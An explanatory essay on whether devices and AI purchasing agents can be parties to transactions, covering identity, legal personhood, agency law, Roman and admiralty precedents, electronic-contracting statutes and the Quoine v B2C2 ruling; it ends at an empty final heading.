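# Can a device or AI agent be a party to a transaction in its own right, and what accountability would that require?

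## What makes something a party to a transaction?

A party to a transaction is whoever acquires the rights and owes the duties that the transaction creates. When a café buys flour from a mill, the café acquires a right to the flour and owes the price. The parties have nearly always been people or organisations that the law treats like people for this purpose, mainly companies. Machines have been equipment that the parties use. A vending machine hands over the drink, but the buyer's contract is with the company that runs it. An AI agent, meaning software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions without step-by-step human direction, can now do much more than a vending machine. It can compare suppliers, negotiate, place an order and pay. In law, the party is still almost always a person or company behind the software. Lawyers, economists and some legislators have begun to ask whether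 the software itself could ever be a party, and what other people would need in place before they dealt with it as one.

### Two purchases

Imagine an electric car that buys its own charge. The owner parks it at a public charging point and goes to bed, and at three in the morning, when electricity is cheap, the car's software agrees a price with the charging company's system and starts the session. Suppose the payment then fails. The charging company will look for its money to the owner, or to whoever opened the charging account. If the company bills twice for one session, the complaint is the owner's to make. And if the quarrel reaches a court, the owner and the company are the ones who sue or defend. The car might come into the case as property, something the court could seize to cover the owner's debt, but it would not come in as a defendant. (With a leased car whose manufacturer runs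 the payment software there are more candidates for the debt. They are still all people or companies.)

Suppose a manufacturer leaves its restocking to an AI purchasing agent. The factory needs 1,000 brackets, the agent orders 10,000, and the supplier's system confirms within seconds. The supplier says the manufacturer owes for all 10,000, and the manufacturer replies that nobody there wanted more than 1,000. Who bears the cost of the other 9,000 depends on contract law, particularly its rules about authority and mistake. It could be the manufacturer, the supplier, or perhaps the firm that sold the software, all of which can complain and be sued. For now, the agent can't bear the cost because it has no money and no standing in court.

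Runaway orders are a common worry in this field. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote an example of an order for a thousand pizzas from a 2024 podcast with the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. They think the checks built into online commerce will deal with much of the danger, but grant that agents work fast and so might make more mistakes, and more expensive ones, than human buyers do. They also describe a dispute over an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a customer in 2022 that a discount was available. The airline refused the discount and later suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable.

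Consumers can now buy a limited version of the purchasing agent. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched a payment service for its agents, at first for subscribers to one of its paid plans in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent pays by card without access to the card details, every purchase requires a security check, and cardholders keep their existing protections for eligible disputes. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) explains that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. That approval keeps the legal position fairly simple, because a person has agreed to this purchase at this price. But OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases without approving each one, within set limits on spending, category or time, according to Reuters' *OpenAI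 Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). The bracket order would then be possible, at least up to the limit.

AI shopping agents still make many mistakes. In the autumn of 2026, the card network Visa sent 22 of them on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Retailers say sales through agents are small so far.

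### Five things that ordinary speech runs together

The claims that a device "has an identity", "acts for itself" and "counts as a person" are different, though people talk as though they were much the same. There are at least five separate ideas here, and they apply differently to the car and the purchasing agent.

| | What it means | The car | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A label, number or key that picks out one thing among others | Yes: number plate, chassis number | Yes: account name, access key |
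| Identity | What lets others recognise the same thing again and attach a record of conduct to it | Yes: one body with one history | Shaky: the software can change or multiply behind one account name |
| Being able to act | Selecting actions that have effects in the world | Yes, within a narrow range | Yes, within a wide range |
| Legal personhood | The status of holding rights and duties in law, such as owning property, contracting, and suing or being sued | No | No |
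| Moral personhood | The status of a being whose own interests or responsibility matter morally | No serious case for it | Disputed |

Anyone can print a number plate, and a thief can put it on a different car. For an identifier to establish identity, others have to be able to tell that they are dealing with the same thing as last time. With a car, they can mostly do this by looking at it. This is harder with the purchasing agent, because the manufacturer might swap the underlying model overnight and keep the account name. A supplier who trusts the account because of two years of sensible orders would then be trusting a model that placed none of them. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing after a workshop on infrastructure for AI agents, point out that people can fork an agent into separate versions, clone it or merge it with another. They say an identification scheme has to work for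 an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds as well as for one that lasts 20 years. The identifier they propose works like a licence plate. It means little on its own, but with a registry it would let an injured party trace the agent to a legally responsible person, without making the agent itself a person of any kind.

Desai and Riedl observe that self-driving vehicles and robot vacuums work within fixed constraints, while agents built on large language models have no obvious limit to the actions they can generate. The purchasing agent can therefore take a much wider range of actions than the car, but that by itself implies nothing about its legal or moral standing. Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, whom Desai and Riedl quote, expressly separate how far a system behaves as an agent from whether it is conscious or has interests that count morally.

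Legal personhood is a status that the law confers, and legislators can confer it on things that cannot act. New Zealand gave it to the Whanganui River in 2017, so the river can hold rights, although people have to act in its name. The purchasing agent can order the brackets itself but cannot hold any rights. No legal system has yet made an AI system a legal person, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), although proposals in Argentina and Delaware would create companies for AI agents to run.

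Opinions on the moral personhood of AI systems range from the view that they have no inner life to the view that some are already conscious. Lawmakers can decide whether an AI agent may be a party to a transaction without resolving this disagreement. A company can own a warehouse and go to court over it, though hardly anyone thinks a company can suffer. A legislature could likewise make an AI agent a legal person purely for convenience, without considering its welfare. It could also conclude that some AI system's interests matter and protect them without letting the system sign contracts.

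The fourth row of the table determines who is a party, because only a legal person can acquire the rights and owe the duties. The first two rows matter in practice because the other side needs to know whom it is dealing with and how they have behaved before.

### Principal, agent and controller

The word "agent" causes confusion because law and computing use it differently. In law, an agent is a person who has power to change someone else's legal position. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the case law, describes a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another person, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. When an employee in the purchasing department signs an order for 1,000 brackets, the order binds the employer, who is the party to the transaction. The employee ordinarily is not a party.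 Calling software an agent in the legal sense would therefore not support the idea that it is a party, since a legal agent makes deals for somebody else. The Restatement also requires both principal and agent to be persons, and it treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

Computer scientists require much less of an agent. Blycha and colleagues reduce the technical concept to three properties: the system can plan and act independently, it runs without step-by-step human control, and it pursues a goal with little human intervention. Such a system need not be a person or have anyone's authority. Desai and Riedl distinguish an agent in computing, which is a tool that adds to its user's capacity, from an agent in law, which extends the principal's legal personality.

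Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds the law of human agents useful for diagnosing problems with software agents. Like a human agent, a purchasing agent may know things that its principal does not, has discretion, and may not be loyal. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt doubts that they will work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale nobody can follow. Desai and Riedl also use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and they look to software engineering for most of the remedies. They worry that talking about software as if it were a human agent will lead to legal personhood for software, and so to liability shields (rules that keep a company's debts from reaching its owners) and less accountability. Hadfield and colleagues see that risk too, but they also describe legal personhood as a way to impose responsibilities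 on AI agents, so the disagreement is partly about who would end up paying.

The traditional picture has no settled place for a third role, the controller, which is the person or organisation able to direct, change or stop a device or AI agent. The controller is often the principal, but need not be. The car buys electricity on behalf of its owner, who is therefore the principal, but a carmaker that can rewrite the car's software remotely is also a controller. Similarly, the purchasing agent may run on a software firm's servers. If that firm's latest update caused the extra zero, the firm could have prevented the mistake but has no contract with the bracket supplier. The supplier will pursue the manufacturer that was buying the brackets, and the manufacturer may then pursue the software firm.

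A supplier can see little of this. Blycha and colleagues imagine a bank's payment agent and a corporate customer's treasury agent settling a payment between them. Each agent has access keys, which establish that it may connect to the other's systems, but the limits on what each may pay or instruct are in documents that neither agent can read at the time. Blycha and colleagues have reason to stress this gap because they are arguing for their own registry scheme, but permission to log in is different from authority to bind a company, with or without that scheme. A supplier who sees a valid login still doesn't know whether the agent's limit was 1,000 brackets or 10,000.

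### What accountability consists of

The obvious objection to treating the purchasing agent as a party is that it could not be held to account. Assessing that objection requires a definition of accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, offers one that applies widely, though he was writing about officials and institutions in the European Union. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever hears the account, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

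Two details of this definition matter for machines. First, transparency is not enough, because an actor can publish its records without any specific forum having to examine them. Second, the actor must face possible consequences. Some scholars would drop this condition, but Bovens keeps it because he thinks the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely providing information. The forum need not impose the sanctions itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a wrong and leave the remedy to someone with more power. The forum also need not be the actor's principal. For a card purchase, it might be the card network. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Visa handles refunds and chargebacks (reversals of disputed card payments) for purchases by OpenAI's agents.

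A forum can question an actor only if it knows who the actor is. When the actor is software, someone may first have to identify it, so accountability for machines must include traceability.

After that, the purchasing agent can keep a log of every step that led to the order. If asked why it ordered 10,000 brackets, it can give a fluent explanation and answer further questions, though the explanation may not give the true cause, which is part of Kolt's doubt about monitoring. The car can supply its charging records. An auditor can examine either machine's conduct and find it wrong. But neither machine has a legal duty to do any of this. A person or company has the duty to keep the log, hand it over and vouch for it.

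Consequences for the agent are the hardest requirement to meet. The manufacturer can switch the agent off or lower its spending limit, and the supplier can block its account, which may well prevent the next bad order. But Blycha and colleagues argue that sanctions change human conduct through a person's body, assets and feelings, that an AI agent has none of these in the ordinary sense, and that punishing it has not been shown to change what it does next. They compare the agent to a child, whose legal responsibilities the law divides between child and parent. That arrangement works because a parent can keep up with a child, which nobody can do with software that acts at machine speed in many copies.

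In practice, too, a sanction aimed at the machine tends to penalize someone else. If the charging company blocks the car after a failed payment, the owner is left with a flat battery. If the purchasing agent is switched off, the bracket supplier has still shipped 10,000 brackets and still needs to be paid by someone with money.

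## How does having an identity differ from being a person?

A supplier may ask whether the purchasing agent is the same one that ordered sensibly for two years, which is a question of identity, and who owes for the brackets, which is a question of legal personhood. Identifying a human customer usually answers both, so suppliers seldom notice that the questions are separate. But Roman merchants gave credit to slaves, whom they could identify but who were not legal persons, and an electricity company is a legal person even though it has no face or body to recognize.

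### Locke on sameness and responsibility

John Locke (1694), in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, argues that we cannot say whether a thing is still the same until we say what kind of thing it is. A lump of matter becomes a different lump if it loses one atom, but an oak stays the same oak from seedling to great tree because its changing parts share one continuous life. Locke thinks a machine such as a watch is a little like the oak, since its parts work together for a purpose. On that view, the electric car can be the same car after new tyres and a new battery, and its charging records are the history of one thing. This does not settle whether the car is answerable for any of that history.

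Locke uses "person" to mean whoever is answerable for an action. He calls it "a forensic term", one that belongs to the law courts, because it assigns actions to someone along with the credit or blame for them. It applies only to intelligent agents who can follow a law and be happy or miserable. He thinks consciousness makes someone the same person over time, because a person is aware of past actions as their own. The same human being might therefore not always be the same person. In his example, the soul of a prince moves into the body of a cobbler with the prince's memories. Locke says that the result is the same person as the prince, accountable only for what the prince did, though everyone else would take him for the cobbler. If the cobbler had left a leather merchant's bill unpaid, the merchant could correctly identify the man but, if Locke is correct, that person would not be accountable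 for the debt.

The merchant could hardly do better, and Locke recognizes the problem. Courts punish a man for what he did when drunk, even if he remembers none of it, because others can prove the act and he can't prove that he wasn't conscious of it. Locke thinks this is just, given how little courts can know, and leaves a more accurate verdict to the Last Judgement. *Locke on Personal Identity*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a long dispute over whether he was explaining what makes someone the same person or only how we judge it. The distinction makes little practical difference in court, since judges can track a body (or a chassis number) but can't inspect a consciousness.

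An AI agent might pass part of Locke's test, because it can take account of a law when choosing what to do. Lawmakers who insisted on the whole test would also have to decide whether the agent could be happy or miserable. But legal systems have never applied the test consistently. They have denied legal personhood to human beings who plainly passed the test and granted personhood to things that plainly fail it.

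### The slave's fund

A Roman slave was a human being with a mind, a reputation and often considerable skill in business, but Roman law treated him as property. In Scott's (1932) translation of *The Digest or Pandects*, the jurist Ulpian explains that a slave can neither owe nor be owed anything. Yet slaves ran banks, factories, shops and even schools, according to *Callistus' Case* (Zwalve, 2002). Many did so with a peculium, a fund that the master set apart for the slave to trade with. It could contain money, goods, land, debts owed by customers and other slaves. The master still owned it and could take it back.

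Suppose a slave called Stichus bought grain on credit for 90 coins and could not pay. The grain merchant could sue the master, but the master's liability stopped at the value of the fund. The master could also deduct whatever Stichus owed him before the merchant got anything. If the fund held 100 coins and Stichus owed his master 30, the merchant could recover at most 70. Zwalve thinks that other creditors usually found very little left. (The owners of a modern company are worse placed, since its creditors normally come before its shareholders.)

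The cap had exceptions. A master who had authorised a deal was liable for the whole debt because, Ulpian reasoned, the merchant had then in a sense contracted with the master himself. The authority could be general, as when a master told people to do whatever business they liked with his slave Stichus at the master's risk. A master was also liable in full for deals that a slave made while managing the master's shop, if the deals were part of that business. If the master had gained from a deal, he was liable for that gain even where it exceeded the fund. In AD 222 a creditor called Callistus, whose claim was larger than the fund, asked the emperor Alexander Severus whether he could get the rest. The emperor's office confirmed the cap and told him about the exceptions for shop managers and for gains.

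A merchant might lend to Stichus because he knew him and how he had behaved before, so the slave's identity mattered a great deal. The legal claim, though, was against the master, and the fund set its size. Zwalve argues that the nearest thing to a separate legal entity was the fund, not the slave, and cites a Roman lawyer who compared a peculium to a man. (It is born, grows, shrinks and dies.)

This legal precedent comes from an unjust institution. It let owners profit from the talents of people they held in slavery while limiting their own losses, and its success as a business device does not excuse it. Only the accounting carries over to the purchasing agent. A manufacturer could set aside £5,000 to back the agent's purchases and agree with its suppliers that they can collect no more than that. This would not require the agent to be a legal person, and the manufacturer would still be the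 party to the transactions.

### Suing a ship

In admiralty law a claimant can sue a ship, whereas the grain merchant could not sue Stichus. Under the rule in the US Supreme Court's *The Moses Taylor* (1866), the court seizes the vessel, treats it as the defendant and passes judgment on it. *Bring the vessel to court* (Corcione, 2013) quotes a 1902 American case in which the judges described an unlaunched ship as so much wood and iron, but said that at its launch it acquires a name and "a personality of her own". In *Peters v Taulane* (1921) another American court called a ship a juridical person, with rights, duties and the capacity to contract.

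None of this depends on ships having minds. A ship can do great damage and then sail away, and its owner may be abroad or hard to trace, so the claimant asks a court to arrest the ship in port. If the owner comes forward to defend the case, the owner also becomes personally liable and may lose other property. If nobody comes forward, the court can sell the ship, and the claimant gets at most what is left from the sale after higher-ranking claims are paid.

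A ship may be liable even when its owner did not choose the person at fault. Quimbee's *The China* summarises an 1868 American case about a steamship leaving New York under a local pilot, as state law required. The pilot's gross mismanagement caused a collision that sank another vessel. The trial court held the steamship itself liable, and the first appeal court agreed.

The owner still bears the cost of such a judgment, and the fiction has critics for that reason. West's *Arbitrations, Admiralty actions in rem and the arrest of ships* opens with the complaint that a fiction is a poor reason to take one man's property to pay for another man's wrong. In the late 1990s the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the owners are in substance the defendants in these cases. Teare objects in *The Admiralty Action in Rem and the House of Lords* that some claims remain enforceable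 against a ship after it changes hands, which is hard to explain if the claim was always against the previous owner.

According to Corcione, the United States is now almost alone in treating ships as persons. Civil law countries such as France don't allow actions against a ship, and their courts arrest it as the owner's property. That suggests a creditor's security depends less on calling the ship a person than on being able to recognise it, hold it and sell it. The purchasing agent has an account name but no physical object for a court to seize, so a court that shut down one copy of the software might have nothing to sell.

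### Companies and the people inside them

A company is a clearer case of legal personhood than a ship. Zwalve traces the joint-stock form to the Dutch East India Company of 1602. A company still owes its debts even if every director, shareholder and employee leaves and it moves to another city. It has no body for a creditor to recognise, so the law has to give it an identity, largely by keeping a register.

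Companies do show that a legal person needs no mind of its own. They are weaker evidence that the law can do without people, because people sign for the company and a court can question them. Visa Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, makes the human element essential. He holds that a company with many members is a legal person in its own right because it pursues a collective purpose, which no single member can normally call off. A one-person company, on his account, merely gives its owner a second set of assets and debts under another name. (Most company lawyers would call both of them legal persons.)

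Kurki also imagines a foundation for preserving an old manuscript. An AI system does all the work, and the foundation's rules require it to be replaced with a newer one every five years. Each system can hold rights as administrator until its successor takes over. The foundation remains the same legal person even though the system doing its work changes. By contrast, a slave freed by a Roman master became a legal person while remaining the same man, known to the same merchants and often still in the same trade.

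### Kurki's bundle

Whether something is a legal person may have no simple answer if the law can grant some features of personhood and withhold others. Kurki treats legal personhood as a bundle of separable elements, including owning property, being able to make contracts, bearing legal responsibility, having basic protections and not being anyone's property. An infant, for example, has the protections but cannot make contracts or stand trial.

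Kurki argues against what he calls the orthodox view, that a legal person is whatever holds rights and duties. Suppose a legislature comes to believe that household robots feel pain and bans cruelty to them. If the robots do matter morally, they now have a right, but their owners can still sell them. Animals have similar protections, and lawyers do not generally conclude that animals are legal persons. Kurki thinks the robots would probably be legal persons if nobody could own them and they had much wider protection, so that trying to shut one down counted as attempted homicide.

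Kurki distinguishes three contexts for AI, which call for different parts of the bundle. The moral context, which he calls the "ultimate-value" context, concerns whether an AI system matters for its own sake, and its main elements are protections. The responsibility context concerns whether the law can hold the system liable for what it does. The commercial context concerns buying and selling, so it calls for ownership, the power to contract and the particular rights that contracts create. Kurki thinks a legal contract, unlike perhaps a moral one, requires only that others can rely on the system to adjust its later behaviour to fit what it has signed, whether or not it experiences anything.

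In the commercial context, he uses two scales that discussions of "autonomy" tend to confuse. They are separateness, which concerns whose assets are liable for a debt, and independence, which concerns whether anyone can overrule the system's decisions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separateness | The AI trades with its owner's assets | The AI trades from a distinct fund, which the owner can take back | The fund is wholly distinct and nobody can take it back |
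| Independence | Everything the AI does counts as the owner's act | Someone can, for example, cancel the AI's contracts afterwards | Nobody can interfere with its decisions |

A bank's trading software scores low on both scales, even if it makes thousands of trades without human help, because the bank is the party to every trade. A teenager with savings scores high on separateness because her father's creditors cannot claim her savings, but her father can normally control how she spends them. Stichus and his fund belong in the middle column for separateness. Kurki also puts an AI-run subsidiary of a bank there, and regards it as an extension of the bank's personhood because the bank can end the arrangement at any time.

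### Choosing the obligations

Kurki uses the bundle to organise the debate and does not say whether AI systems should be legal persons. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, describe a similar bundle and want lawmakers to use it when designing laws. They define personhood as an addressable bundle of obligations, made up of what the entity owes to others (its responsibilities) and what others owe to it (its rights). The entity is "addressable" if others can identify it, communicate with it and make it face consequences, which requires something like a proper name. On their account, personhood therefore requires an address, which is close to what "identity" means here. But an address need not come with any obligations, as with the licence plates that Hadfield and colleagues propose for agents.

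Leibo and colleagues take unbundling from research on property by Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, who described communities where someone may use a piece of land but not sell it. Lawmakers could likewise expose an AI agent to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it make contracts without deciding that it is conscious. Leibo and colleagues argue that a harmful agent with no traceable owner would need responsibilities like a ship's. An AI "elder" that had taught and advised a community for generations might need protections like the Whanganui River's, because of what it had come to mean to people there.

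Kurki would reject the river as a model because he denies that a body of water can be a legal person, even if a legislature declares it one. In his view, a body of water is not valuable for its own sake, so nobody can owe it anything. Leibo and colleagues reject such limits and regard all personhood, moral as well as legal, as a status that communities confer.

Slavery is a hard case for that view. Roman law's treatment of Stichus was useful to the people who had a say in it, but most people now think it wronged him. Leibo and colleagues answer the general charge of relativism by saying we can criticise a society's norms for their consequences, for the reasons people give for them, or from the standpoint of other norms, without appealing to a moral truth outside every culture. Anyone who thinks Stichus was a moral person before any Roman recognised him as one will find this answer too weak,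 but they could still accept unbundling for commercial purposes.

### Owing without owning

Unbundling also has to work in practice. Suppose a legislature gives the purchasing agent only one element of the bundle, the duty to pay for what it orders. The supplier sues over the 10,000 brackets and wins, but the agent cannot own money, so it has no lawful way to pay the debt, now or later.

The law can impose duties on an entity while giving it almost no rights. Kurki cites slaves in the United States, whom the law held criminally responsible while treating them as property, and calls this purely "onerous" legal personhood. He suggests that the law could threaten to disable an AI system that disobeys, and that a system with goals might then obey because it could not pursue them once disabled. But disabling the system would not compensate an unpaid supplier, and Kurki accepts that economic sanctions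 require the system to own property. The personified ship has a similarly one-sided status. In the 1902 case that Corcione quotes, a claimant can sue the ship in the ship's own name, but the ship can sue only in its owner's name. Creditors can accept this because the ship itself is worth money.

Leibo and colleagues propose more than one way to supply the missing asset. One is a "digital peculium", which is registered capital or insurance to cover the losses an agent may cause. A human or a company could own the capital, so the agent would need no property rights. The owner would then owe the debt, up to a limit, as in Rome. Another is to require agents to register before they trade, and to let a court seize the registration of one that did harm. Losing its registration would keep the agent out of the market, but it would pay for the brackets only if the court could sell the registration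 to somebody else, as it can sell an arrested ship. Such a sale fits badly with their suggestion that identities be non-transferable, so that a bad record stays with whoever earned it.

A more promising reply is to unbundle ownership as well. The law could let the agent hold money in an account that it may use only to meet its own debts. That is still a right, so "duties without any rights" is unworkable where the duty is to pay money, unless somebody else owns the fund. But it is a very small right, and the case for unbundling depends on lawmakers being able to grant it without granting the rest, not on every element being able to stand alone.

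Another problem arises when the agent owes the price but the manufacturer receives the brackets. Once the agent's account is empty, the manufacturer has brackets that nobody has to pay for. Roman jurists knew this problem. In Scott's translation, the jurist Labeo calls it "most unjust" for a master to profit from a slave's theft without being accountable. The rule on gains let creditors pursue a master for what he had gained from a slave's deals, even when the fund could not cover the debt. A legislature that let an AI agent owe money in its own name would need a similar rule for whoever ends up with the goods.

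## Whose contract is it when a machine makes the deal today?

If the bracket supplier went to court, it would sue the manufacturer, because existing law treats an offer or acceptance sent by a machine as the act of the person or company using the machine. Lawyers call this attribution. It identifies the parties, but it doesn't settle whether the manufacturer has to pay for all 10,000 brackets, which is usually the harder question.

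### The statutes

American legislators dealt with attribution early, through a 1999 model statute called the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, one state's version of the Act's main rule on machines, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human being. The model Act leaves the content of the contract to ordinary contract law.

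The drafters' official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, so the intention that contract law requires must come from how people program and use it. Section 9 of the Act attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, which includes anything done by the person's tools. One of the drafters' examples, a computer that automatically orders goods when it receives stock information, is close to the purchasing agent. The drafters assumed that such programs would stay within preset instructions. But they foresaw that software might one day learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

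The drafters also considered a buyer who orders 100 widgets but whose own system changes the number to 1,000. If the two firms had agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one followed it, that firm can escape the erroneous order, provided the procedure would have caught the error. Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies.

Individuals get more help. Someone who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's machine can back out if the machine gave them no chance to correct it, provided they report the error promptly, return the goods and have not benefited from them. But the mistake has to be the individual's own, so a shopper whose AI agent orders ten kettles instead of one would probably not qualify. Shoppers who delegate to an agent may therefore lose a protection they would have had if they had placed the order themselves.

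The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed what the system did. The Model Law expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which may produce different outputs from the same input, so it covers agents built on large language models.

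Article 7 lets the two sides agree on their own procedure for attributing the system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". In its guide to the Model Law, UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors that help to identify this person, including who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. All three point to the bracket manufacturer, even if the agent runs on a software firm's servers. The manufacturer cannot avoid attribution solely because the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL adds that the article is meant to link the output to a person rather than to the system, and that it does not decide who is liable for what.

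Article 8, which is optional, covers unexpected results. The supplier could not rely on the order for 10,000 if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it. Some negotiators thought existing law could handle the problem and that a special rule might interfere with that law. Others thought some countries would find the rule useful.

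### Agreement when nobody knew the terms

Statutes can declare that a contract exists, but they don't fully explain why. Chopra and White describe the puzzle in *Artificial Agents*. A contract needs two parties who agree on its terms and intend to be legally bound. The purchasing agent is not a legal person, so the parties can only be the manufacturer and the supplier. Yet nobody at either firm knew about the order for 10,000 brackets when their systems made the deal, so it is hard to see how the firms could have agreed to its terms or intended to be bound by them.

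One solution is to treat the software as a tool, like a telephone or a fax machine, so that whatever it does counts as the user's act, intended or not. Chopra and White note that this is stricter than the rule for human agents, since an employer can sometimes disown an employee's unauthorised deal. They expect the approach to last for some time because it is convenient, but think it will become less realistic as software acts more independently. It could also be unjust and wasteful to hold the user liable for everything an erratic program does.

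Another solution relies on a standing offer. A company that runs a competition makes an offer to the whole world, and anyone can accept it by following the rules. In the same way, a manufacturer that connects a purchasing agent to the market could be offering to honour the deals made through it. Critics reply that this works for a vending machine, where the owner has fixed the price, but not for software that settles the terms itself. Chopra and White would limit the offer to terms that the other side could reasonably believe the user would accept. They reach much the same result from the objective theory of contract, under which a person's agreement depends on what they led others to believe, whatever they privately thought. In their view, the theory can apply to software that acts independently, since a good employee also makes decisions alone and is still predictable, but it fails when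 the software behaves erratically.

A more radical solution would make the software a legal agent, able to bind its user within the limits of its authority. The Restatement, however, requires an agent to be a person. Chopra and White answer that Roman slaves could make contracts for their masters even though they were not legal persons. They acknowledge that a legal agent must also understand the nature of what it is doing, and they think the law would have to adapt this requirement for software.

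The three solutions can be applied to the bracket order in two situations. In one, the supplier is used to orders of all sizes and has no reason to be suspicious. In the other, the factory has ordered exactly 1,000 brackets every month for two years.

| | The supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake | The supplier should have suspected a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The manufacturer owes for all 10,000 | The manufacturer owes for all 10,000, unless the law of mistake releases it |
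| Standing offer | The manufacturer owes for all 10,000 | No contract for 10,000 |
| Legal agent | The manufacturer owes for all 10,000 if it authorised orders of that size or let the supplier think it had | The manufacturer owes for all 10,000 only if it really had authorised orders of that size |

The choice of theory therefore makes little difference to an ordinary mistaken order. It matters more when the supplier ought to have noticed the mistake, or when the agent had no authority, real or apparent. A supplier that relied on a human agent's false claim to authority can sue the agent, but it can't sue software that is not a legal person. It might be able to sue the software's designer. Making the software a legal person would fill the gap, but Chopra and White think people rarely sue on this ground, and that contracting alone does not justify the change.

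### Quoine and the ten-bitcoin price

When software on both sides makes the contract, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts, which is harder than saying what a sales manager reading an order "should have suspected". The Singapore Court of Appeal addressed this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, constantly placing its own buy and sell orders so that customers had someone to trade with. Its program set prices by checking other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program to match. The program could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days, the exchange ran short of orders.

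B2C2, an English trading firm, also used a program to make markets there. The program calculated its prices from the orders already on the exchange. In case there were too few, Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed almost all of the program, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, compared with a market price of about 0.04.

On 19 April the shortage of orders caused Quoine's system to flag two customers as possibly unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin. The buyers didn't have that much, and their accounts went negative. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

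Quoine's terms of use described a completed order as irreversible. A warning on its website reserved a power to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts found the warning was not part of the contract. Quoine therefore argued that the trades were never valid, because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it.

The court held that each trade was a contract between B2C2 and the buyer, even though neither knew beforehand that there would be a trade or on what terms. Nobody argued that the programs were parties. To decide what B2C2 knew, the court looked at the programmer's state of mind, because both programs were deterministic and ran exactly as programmed, so the relevant human decisions were made in programming them. The judges also counted anything that the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned before the contract was made. Otherwise a trader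 could discover that its software was exploiting a mistake and let it continue.

The test was whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he was not. Boonen included the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had twice lowered it, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The choice was opportunistic but not sinister. Quoine pointed to an email Boonen sent the morning after the trades, with a subject line about a major database breakdown. The court thought the email showed only what he knew afterwards, and that a man who had planned to exploit a breakdown would hardly have reacted that way.

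The majority also rejected the defence because the buyers were wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Under the common law, only a mistake about a term could make the contract void in this way.

B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, but lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it. The four-to-one majority included Singapore's Chief Justice and a former Chief Justice of Australia (Fountain Court Chambers, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020).

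The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought the majority was asking about the wrong moment. Neither side could have been aware of the mistake when it happened, because neither was watching. He would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances of the trades as they took place. He also argued that a court can intervene when someone tries to keep the benefit of a fundamental mistake after discovering it. On this view the trades could be undone. The majority called a similar test wholly artificial, because the traders had chosen a method of dealing that gave nobody a final chance to check the terms.

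The two approaches could lead to different results for the brackets. Suppose the supplier's software accepts any order the warehouse can fill. Its programmer was not trying to exploit anyone, so on the majority's approach the manufacturer would probably have to pay, even though the quantity is clearly a term of the contract. On Mance's approach, a court could ask what the supplier's sales manager would have thought of an order ten times the usual size, and she would probably have phoned to check it.

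The majority also relied heavily on the programs being deterministic. It is much less clear how a court should treat an agent built on a large language model, whose developers have never heard of the factory and can't predict what the agent will order. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the open question of whose state of mind matters if no human takes part when the contract is formed. One possible answer, based on the judges' reference to the person running the program, is whoever gave the agent its instructions, though that person may know little more than the developers about a particular order.

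### Can a company disown its software?

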